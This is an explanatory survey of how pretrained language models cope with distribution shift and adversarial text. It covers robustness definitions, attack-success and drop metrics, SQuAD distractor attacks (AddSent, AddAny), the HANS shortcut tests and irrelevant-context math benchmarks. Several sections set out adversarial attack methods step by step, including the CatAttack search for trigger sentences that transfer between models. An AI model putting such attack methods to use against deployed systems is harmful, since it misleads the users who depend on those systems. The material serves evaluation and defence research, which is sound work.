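# How Pretrained Language Models Handle Unfamiliar and Adversarial Text

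## What robustness means and how it is measured

In natural language processing (NLP), the robustness of a language model is the degree to which its answers stay correct when its input differs from the text it learned from. The difference may be unintended, as when a company applies a classifier trained on film reviews to tweets, or a customer types in a hurry. It may also be deliberate, as when a spammer respells a few words to get past a filter. Interest in robustness grew as language models that matched or beat people on standard tests failed on inputs that people find no harder than the originals.

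A *pretrained language model* is a neural network trained on a large amount of general text before anyone adapts it to a task. In pretraining, the network predicts missing words or the next word, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. The correct words are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use a large part of the public web.

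*Fine-tuning* continues the training on labelled examples of one task. It was the normal way to use BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), two pretrained models used in much of the older research. *Prompting* changes no parameters. The user writes an instruction and adds the text to work on, and the model continues from there. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes this input as [P, x], where P is the prompt and x is the sample, such as a review or question, or as [P, E, x] when a few worked examples E are added between them. Researchers call prompting without examples zero-shot and prompting with examples few-shot. They call what the model gains from the examples *in-context learning*.

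Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. A common word such as "wonderful" may be a single token that occurred many thousands of times in pretraining. Swapping two letters gives "wodnerful", which is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, perhaps "wo", "dn" and "erful". A human reader barely notices the change, but the network receives a different sequence of numbers.

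### The tasks and the GLUE benchmark

Four tasks recur in this research. In *sentiment analysis*, the model decides whether a text is positive or negative. In *paraphrase detection*, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In *natural language inference* (NLI), it is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows, "The dogs are sitting" contradicts the premise, and "The dogs are chasing a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true. In *question answering*, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage.

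Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, gathered nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. These six matter most for robustness:

| Dataset | Task | Source of the text | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment, two classes | film reviews | 67,000 |
| QQP | paraphrase | questions from the website Quora | 364,000 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | news | 3,700 |
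| MNLI | NLI, three classes | ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | 393,000 |
| QNLI | does this sentence answer the question? | Wikipedia | 105,000 |
| RTE | NLI, two classes | news and Wikipedia | 2,500 |

GLUE derives QNLI from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset about Wikipedia paragraphs, by pairing each question with single sentences from its paragraph. RTE has two classes because GLUE merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment". The other three datasets cover grammaticality, graded similarity and what pronouns refer to. A system's GLUE score is the unweighted average of its task scores.

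GLUE includes a small test of robustness in MNLI, which has a "matched" test section with the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" section with other kinds. Most of the benchmark, though, takes its training and test examples from the same source. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) counted over 20 systems that had passed the human baseline on GLUE. Their scores mainly show that they handle new examples of familiar text well.

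### One definition for three lines of research

Until recently, different groups of researchers studied different kinds of failure and used different terms for them. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers these failures with one definition. The training data come from a probability distribution P₀. Test data from P₀ are *in-distribution* (ID), and test data from a shifted distribution P̃ are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The shift is a *covariate shift* if the distribution of inputs differs, P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X), and a *label shift* if the mix of correct answers differs, P₀(Y) ≠ P̃(Y).

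Li and colleagues interpret three lines of research as studies of covariate shift. Work on *domain generalization* trains a model on one genre or population and tests it on another, such as film reviews and then tweets. Work on *dataset bias* tests a model on examples with a *shortcut* removed, where a shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the task itself. Work on *adversarial robustness* applies a *perturbation* (a typo, a synonym, an added sentence) to a text from P₀ to make the model err. The perturbed texts form their own distribution close to P₀.

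The survey describes what changes in each case using a distinction from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021). *Semantic features* depend on the correct label. For example, a positive review is more likely than a negative one to contain "beautifully". *Background features* are independent of the label. Reviews on the film site IMDB and the book site Goodreads differ in background features, such as "movie" versus "book", but express approval in much the same words. Li and colleagues add *biased features*, which are predictive in the training data but irrelevant to the task.

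A sentiment classifier might be fine-tuned on film reviews in which, by chance, nearly every review containing "French" is favourable. The sentence "I like this French movie" can then be changed in three ways. "I dig this French movie" shifts a semantic feature, because a different word now expresses approval. "I like this French novel" shifts the background, and "I like this Danish movie" removes the biased feature. All three new sentences are positive, but a model that had learned to rely on "French" could misclassify the last one while getting the other two right.

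"French" is also a background feature, and it became a biased one only because of who wrote the training reviews. So a word's category depends on the dataset as well as the word. The categories are also idealized. Arora, Huang and He assume that semantic and background features are statistically independent, which is seldom true of real text (a "predictable" thriller is bad, but a "predictable" car is good). They also classify each dataset by whichever shift dominates. Their main example of semantic shift is a class of input that training did not cover, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. Li and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include misspelt sentiment words.

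### Where the definition strains

Unlike a corpus of tweets, an *adversarial example* exists only relative to a model, because the attacker tries alterations until that model errs and keeps the one that worked. P̃ therefore depends on the model under test, so two models that face the same attack method end up with different test sets. Li and colleagues address this in their account of evaluation, not in their definition. For domain shift and dataset bias, researchers fix a test set and compute an ordinary score such as accuracy, while for attacks they fix the method and count how often it succeeds.

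Researchers can build adversarial examples against one model, the *surrogate*, then save them as a fixed dataset and test other models on it to measure *transferability*. However, the examples that fooled the surrogate may not be the ones that would hurt a newer model most.

Dataset bias also depends partly on the model, because a shortcut in the data does harm only if the model has learned it. Yang and colleagues divide the field differently, into changes in the data, which are independent of any model, and shortcut features, which they call model-oriented.

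The common definition of robustness provides a useful vocabulary for all three kinds of failure, but it gives no reason to expect that a remedy for one will help with the others. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues cite some methods that helped with more than one type of shift and others that helped with one but hurt elsewhere. Filtering biased examples out of the training data, for instance, lowered accuracy on ID data and sometimes on OOD data too. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, point to image recognition, where robustness to artificial perturbations brought little or no robustness to *natural shift*, the kind that arises without an attacker. They found the question underexplored for text.

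This definition also has trouble with labels. Covariate shift requires that the relation between text and correct answer, P(Y|X), stay fixed. Tests of adversarial robustness usually make the more specific requirement that the altered text keep the original's correct answer, because the evaluator reuses the old label. Suppose an attack program turns "a funny film" into "an odd film" because a thesaurus lists the two words as synonyms. The review is no longer clearly positive. A model that now answers "negative" has arguably read it well, but the evaluator marks it wrong. Such examples are common. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an adversarial version of GLUE called AdvGLUE, reports that around 90% of the examples that attack programs produced either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well. Li and colleagues concede that such examples break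 their assumption. They also require the mix of labels to stay fixed, which covariate shift usually does not, and note that one well-known paraphrase dataset violates this condition because its makers rebalanced the labels to stop word overlap from giving the answer away.

Wang, Wang and Yang stress that preserving the label is different from preserving the meaning. Adding a distracting sentence to the end of a passage changes what the passage says but not the answer to the question. Other tests make a small edit that changes the correct label, and a robust model should then change its answer. Li and colleagues describe work on "obstinate" examples, where the correct label has changed but the model keeps its old prediction. Models trained to ignore small changes proved vulnerable to these. A classifier that always answered "positive" would withstand every attack on a positive review, but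 it would get every negative review wrong.

### The worst case and the average

Underneath the vocabulary lie two different goals, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, set down next to each other. For adversarial robustness the developer looks for a model f that solves

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{|\delta|\le \epsilon}\; \ell[f(x+\delta),\,y].$$

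This is easiest to read from the inside out. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each text x with correct answer y, an adversary chooses the perturbation δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the loss greatest. The symbol 𝔼 averages those worst cases over the dataset D, and the developer wants the model for which the average is smallest. For robustness to distribution shift the goal is

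$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^{e}}\; \ell[f(x),\,y].$$

In this setting, which has no adversary, each e is a distribution of text (film reviews, tweets, medical notes) drawn from a collection Q of possible distributions. The developer wants a low average loss across them.

Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can be far apart. If every review in a test set has 20 permissible misspelt versions and the model gets exactly one version of each wrong, it is right 95% of the time on misspellings drawn at random and 0% of the time against an adversary who picks the misspelling. Which number matters depends on whether anyone is trying to make the model fail.

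The notation comes from image recognition, where a perturbation "no larger than ε" is a slight change to each pixel's value. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so Zhu and colleagues replace the limit with a set C of allowed perturbations. Much of the argument about a text attack is about what belongs in C. Li and colleagues observe that if an attacker may substitute any of K vocabulary tokens at each of T positions, there are K^T candidates. For a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is around 10⁸⁹. Real attacks use rules of thumb to search a tiny fraction of these candidates, so a model's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true worst-case accuracy.

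The average also depends on a hidden choice, that of Q. No one can sample all possible kinds of text, so a benchmark uses a handful of datasets instead. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran over 20 models through several types of test. They concluded that some out-of-domain test sets gave no insight into robustness, and that the adversarial evaluations then in use were easy to thwart and did not probe deeply enough. For models trained on much of the web, outsiders also do not know what P₀ was, so they can hardly tell what lies outside it.

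Later definitions are more demanding. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define robustness for prompted models as maintaining performance, consistency and reliability across a wide range of prompts. Their formula adds the loss on the original input, the loss on the most damaging altered input, and a consistency term that measures the distance between the two results, with adjustable weights on the last two. They count hallucination (fluent but false output) as a robustness problem, and admitting ignorance as an acceptable response to unfamiliar input. The consistency term is useful because users dislike getting different answers to the same question, but by itself it would reward a model for being wrong in the same way every time.

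### What the attacker can see

The damage an attacker can do depends on how much of the model they can inspect. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each token's numerical representation. The attacker can combine a gradient with the representation of a candidate replacement to estimate how much that replacement would increase the loss, without running the model on every candidate.

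With *grey-box* access, the attacker sees the model's output scores but not its parameters. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 93%, the attacker deletes one word at a time, measures how far the probability falls, and targets the words whose removal lowers it most. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the final answer, "positive". Attacks at this level commonly paraphrase whole sentences.

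Many papers use "black-box" for any attack that doesn't use gradients, even if it relies heavily on the model's scores. Li and colleagues classify TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which substitute words, and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, as grey-box. Zhu and colleagues call all three black-box, and the 2018 paper that introduced DeepWordBug uses the term in its title. The survey by Wang, Wang and Yang lists the TextFooler paper under white-box methods, so TextFooler has been given all three labels. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker cannot run a score-based attack, even one labelled black-box, directly against a service that returns only a label or a sentence. The attacker has to build the examples on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer.

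### Attack success rate and performance drop rate

The simplest measure is accuracy on the altered data, which Wang, Wang and Yang call *robust accuracy*. Two other measures dominate the studies of attacks. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of originally correct answers that an attack turns into errors. The *performance drop rate* (PDR), which Zhu and colleagues introduced for altered prompts, is the fraction of clean performance lost:

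$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D} M[f([A(P),x]),\,y]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D} M[f([P,x]),\,y]}.$$

A(P) is the prompt after the attack, and M is a score suited to the task. For classification, M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For reading comprehension it is F1, which gives partial credit, and for translation it is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare these tasks on one scale, and a raw loss of ten points is hard to compare when one task starts at 95 and another at 30.

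Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and an attack on those 900 turns 720 of them into errors.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 180 / 1,000 | 18% |
| ASR | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| PDR | 1 − 18/90 | 0.8 |
| Successful attacks as a share of all inputs | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Error rate under attack | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |

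The last two rows show quantities that papers also report as attack success rate. Li and colleagues divide by the size of the whole test set, which gives 72% here. The ChatGPT study by Wang and colleagues prints a formula meant to count only originally correct answers, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeats it. Taken literally, the formula divides by zero wherever the model was wrong to begin with. The ChatGPT study's results nevertheless appear to be plain error rates over the full test set. Its 39.9% for ChatGPT on SST-2 is 59 errors in 148 sentences, and its 24.7% on RTE is 20 errors in 81. The three versions give similar figures on an easy task but diverge on a hard one. If a model starts at 50% accuracy and an attack turns half of its correct answers into errors, the attack has changed 50% of the correct answers, or 25% of the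 whole test set, and the error rate is 75%.

ASR and PDR agree in the example only because the attack left the 100 wrong answers unchanged. An altered prompt applies to every input, so it can correct wrong answers as well as cause errors. If it had also corrected 30 of the 100, accuracy would be 21% and PDR about 0.77, with ASR still at 80%. PDR can even be negative, when the altered prompt works better than the original. Li and colleagues name the number of queries as the other common metric for attacks, meaning how many times the attacker has to query the model to find an example that works. This matters because an attack that needs 20 queries is easier to carry out than one that needs 20,000.

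PDR also isn't quite as neutral a scale as its purpose requires. A model that starts at 90% accuracy and falls to random guessing has a PDR of 0.44 on a two-class task but 0.89 on a task with ten equally common classes.

The more serious mistake is to read a small drop in performance under attack as a sign of quality. A model that guesses at random scores about the same with or without an attack. Drop rates are therefore uninformative for models that cannot do the task. Zhu and colleagues narrowed their selection from nine models to six because some did poorly even with clean prompts.

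A small drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data can reflect low accuracy on familiar data, and this is easier to miss in less extreme cases. Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on different NLI datasets and tested each version on the others. The version trained on RTE scored 75.1% on its own test data and 77.3% on MNLI, a gain of 2.2 points. The version trained on SNLI, a large dataset built from image captions, fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on the same MNLI examples, a loss of 12.2 points. Ranked by the drop, the RTE model looks far more robust. Yet the SNLI model got slightly more right on MNLI, and its test was harder because it had to choose among three labels, while "neutral" and "contradiction" counted as one for the RTE model. The RTE model's accuracy didn't fall because it had not learned the task very well from its 2,500 training examples. The model is small and the results are from 2021,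 so they are weak evidence about current systems, but comparing drops can still mislead in the same way.

The remedy is to report both numbers. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how sensitive models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, are to prompt changes. It reports each model's baseline performance and the change under each type of perturbation, with a plus or minus sign to show whether performance rose or fell.

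## Distracting sentences and shortcuts in reading and inference

In 2017 the best system on SQuAD had an F1 score of 84.7%, not far below the human score of 91.2%. As Li and colleagues describe, a system can often find the answer in the Wikipedia paragraph by locating the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether the systems of the time could do more than that by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The added sentence shared many words with the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same.

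In one of Jia and Liang's examples, a paragraph about Super Bowl 50 says that Peyton Manning, at 39, is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and that John Elway held the earlier record, having won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" A system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". The added sentence is about a different event and gives a jersey number of 37, not an age of 38.

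### How AddSent and AddAny work

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, builds a distractor in four steps:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list that covers 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
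3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers separately correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tests the model on each surviving sentence and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving sentence at random, so it needs no access to the model.

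AddAny drops the requirement that the distractor be a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one position at a time, trying 20 more common words and every word in the question, and keeping whichever lowers the model's expected score most. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. The search takes many queries and requires the model's output probabilities.

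Jia and Liang ran AddSent against 16 published systems on 1,000 questions, and average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. AddAny was too demanding for most of the systems, so they ran it on only four, where the average fell to 6.7%. When they limited AddAny to common words and took none from the question, the average still fell to 46.1%. Human F1 dropped much less, from 92.6% to 89.2% with AddOneSent and 79.5% with AddSent, which keeps the worst of up to five attempts and so gives people more chances to make an ordinary mistake. When AddSent caused an error, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time for systems and 27.3% of the time for people.

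Jia and Liang call this weakness *overstability*, because the systems treated sentences with different meanings as the same. A model that fails on a typo has the opposite fault, since it treats two versions of the same text as different. Overstability may explain why AddSent distractors transferred well between systems. Those built against BiDAF also lowered Match-LSTM, which has a different design, to about 33%. AddAny's gibberish was much more specific to its target. Word sequences that cut one Match-LSTM system to 7.6% left BiDAF at 57.1%.

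Training BiDAF on distractors helped mainly against distractors of the same form. When Jia and Liang added AddSent examples to its training data, its score under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But the retrained model scored only 39.2% when they put the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it saw in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

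All 16 systems predate BERT, so their scores are out of date. Pretraining raised scores on these distractors, but it did not necessarily make models harder to distract. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that a BERT model trained with small perturbations to the numerical representation of its input did best on both AddSent and AddOneSent. The paper attributes this largely to better reading of ordinary paragraphs, and only a little to greater resistance to distractors.

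### Three shortcuts in natural language inference

Models may also rely on shared words as a shortcut in NLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models fine-tuned on MNLI had learned one or more of three heuristics. A model using the *lexical overlap* heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The *subsequence* heuristic applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The *constituent* heuristic also requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

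McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to distinguish the use of these heuristics from real inference. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make every sentence plausible, so that a model could not rely on knowing, for example, that books don't read students. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%. The table gives one misleading pair for each heuristic and BERT's accuracy on pairs where the heuristic is right and where it is wrong.

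| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on the MNLI test set, but on HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time. It misclassified every pair in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older models without BERT's pretraining did about as badly or worse.

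HANS is harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics probably don't explain their errors.

### Why the training data reward shortcuts

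BERT seems to have had the grammatical knowledge needed for HANS. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. They mainly blame the fine-tuning data. In MNLI's training set they counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so a model that follows the heuristic is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"). A second shortcut, which treats an unmatched negation as a sign of contradiction, handles those. Together the two shortcuts are right about 95% of the time, leaving 128 exceptions in a training set of 393,000 pairs. Training reduces the average error, which would hardly change if the model learned English syntax to get those exceptions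 right.

The imbalance comes from how the datasets were made. For MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that follows from it, one that might be true and one that is false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two sections of MNLI's test set. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

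Gururangan and colleagues call the clues *annotation artifacts* and trace them to the workers' habits. The quickest way to contradict a premise is to negate it, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are signs of contradiction. To write something that might be true, workers added a purpose or a cause, which made neutral hypotheses longer. For entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one or deleted words. As a result, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and a model trained on them could learn the lexical overlap heuristic. Some artifacts may come from SNLI's instructions to workers, which included the pair about dogs in a field and animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

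Stronger models benefited from these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Artifacts may not explain the whole gap, because the hard group also includes mislabelled and truly difficult pairs.

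Deleting the easy pairs from the training data does not solve the problem. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the pair is *not* a contradiction. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) instead had people write new examples that a current model got wrong, over several rounds. It reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on these examples, but in the later rounds a RoBERTa model given both sentences did hardly better than one given only the hypothesis.

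McCoy and colleagues instead added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, equal to about 8% of its original size, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of sentence that the added pairs did not cover. When the added pairs left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, BERT got all such sentences wrong, probably because every passive in the added pairs was a non-entailment. Much like BiDAF, it had learned a new shortcut in place of the old one.

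### What larger pretrained models changed

Larger models made real progress on HANS without any added examples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned models on QQP and tested them on PAWS, a paraphrase detection test with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. As in HANS, high word overlap points to the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

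| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

RoBERTa has BERT's design but was pretrained on ten times as much text. More text and a larger model both improved accuracy on HANS, but neither did on PAWS. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% overall on HANS. Half of the pairs are entailed, so it got at least 54% of the misleading pairs right, compared with 4 to 16% for BERT the year before.

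Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining improves results on HANS by letting a model learn more from a few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, rather than by exposing it to sentence patterns that the data lacks. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, so the two groups must have matched words differently.) When Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the non-entailed pairs with the highest word overlap, accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not reduce accuracy.

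This is good evidence that the counterexamples matter, but 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs. Most of those pairs can have only partial overlap, so the models must have learned from a much broader group than the 727 clear cases.

The explanation also accounts for the effect of training time. Accuracy on MNLI levels off after about three passes through the data, and most researchers stopped there. Accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass, because the model takes longer to fit rare examples. Longer fine-tuning alone raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 53.8% in an earlier result to 62.5%, a gain that developers would miss if they stopped training when ordinary test accuracy leveled off.

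For PAWS, QQP contains only 247 comparable counterexamples, and they are harder to learn from. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on nearly 12,000 examples of each test, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. A high HANS score therefore partly reflects how easy it is to learn HANS's handful of templates.

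### Irrelevant facts in math problems

A prompted model has no fine-tuning set in which researchers can count counterexamples, but it may still have learned from textbooks to use every number in a school math problem. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested this with GSM-IC, a dataset that adds irrelevant sentences to grade-school problems from GSM8K. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks how old Jessica is now. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

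Shi and colleagues started from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They varied whether the added sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a character, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. This gave 58,052 problems, and they used 4,000 of them. The table covers Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. "Chain of thought" means that the prompt has a worked example with its reasoning written out, and "least-to-most" means that the example first breaks the problem into smaller questions.

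| Prompting method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Chain of thought, majority vote of 20 answers | 96% | 88.1% | 30% |
| Least-to-most | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Least-to-most, majority vote of 20 answers | 99% | 93.4% | 45% |

The last column is a worst-case measure that depends on the number of versions of each problem (here about 40). Some of the drop in the middle column may come from choosing problems that a model had already solved, since any change might make the model fail a few of them. With plain chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 80.7% when the distracting sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Like the SQuAD systems, Codex had the most trouble with distractors that resembled the rest of the text.

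Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and the share of problems solved in every version from 6% to 15%. So the model could ignore the extra sentence at least some of the time, but did not do so reliably without the instruction.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took a more pessimistic view. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of their 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which may mean that the originals had leaked into the training data. They also emphasized the variation between the 50 sets, such as a gap of over 12 points between the best and worst sets for Gemma2-9B. That variation is weaker evidence, because a model with an 85% chance of solving each question would show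 a gap of about 16 points across 50 sets of 100 questions by luck alone.

Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp by adding a clause to each math problem that seems relevant but has no bearing on the answer. Performance fell for every model they tested, by up to 65%. They conclude that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

### Is the added clause really irrelevant?

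The main objection to such tests is that an added clause can change how a reasonable reader understands the problem. Suppose a farmer picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, five of Tuesday's apples are rotten, and pupils must work out how many apples the farmer has. The official answer would be 70. But people usually mention things for a reason, so a pupil who answers 65 has arguably understood the problem better than the person who wrote it. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) make the general point that such tests, including Mirzadeh and colleagues', can introduce ambiguity.

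Two findings suggest that models are distracted by irrelevant sentences, not just interpreting them differently. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their added sentences left the answers unchanged, and some, such as one about a stranger's shoe size, could hardly mislead anyone. Accuracy still fell with off-topic sentences, though by less. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models worked examples before the test problem, either several solved versions of the same question or problems with similar irrelevant clauses. The models still struggled, even though the examples made the intended reading clear. This is the stronger evidence, because a model that was merely interpreting the clause differently should have changed its interpretation. It doesn't settle every item, though, and the size of the GSM-NoOp drops probably reflects a mixture of distraction and reasonable disagreement about what the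 clauses mean.

Irrelevant information can distract people too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

### Distractors and reasoning models

Added text is much less likely to make a problem ambiguous when it has nothing to do with the problem. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) introduced CatAttack, a search for sentences that cause errors when added to any math problem. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o wrote candidate sentences, and the attackers tried them on DeepSeek V3 because it was cheap to run. They then tried the best ones on DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model derived from it. Both are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The sentences increased the likelihood of a wrong answer by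 more than 300%. One of them, "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives", more than doubled it.

These are relative increases in error, which can sound worse than they are. If a model goes from 1 error in 100 problems to just over 4, its error rate has risen by more than 300%, but it still gets nearly 96% of the problems right. It is worrying, though, that the sentences transferred so easily from a weaker model to a stronger one and from one problem to another.

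Later work looked at how distraction happens. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated synthetic problems from diagrams of the reasoning steps to control exactly which distractors went in. The distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those in training, which is more encouraging than the result for BiDAF. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. The model gave the distractor much more attention (the weight placed on each earlier token when producing the next) when its answer was wrong. That fits the idea that the distractor caused the error, but a model that is already going wrong might also attend more to all the earlier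 text.

Writing out their reasoning seems to help models more often than it hurts them. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked over 20 models to judge how likely one event was given others, with and without irrelevant text in the prompt. When the prompt included irrelevant text, many models gave more consistent judgments if they reasoned step by step first. The questions have no single correct answer, so the result shows greater consistency, not greater accuracy.

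Two benchmarks from 2026 rewrite entire problems without changing the answers. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) rewords 1,108 questions, which cover logic puzzles, family-relation puzzles, number series and directions. Without worked examples in the prompt, performance fell by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

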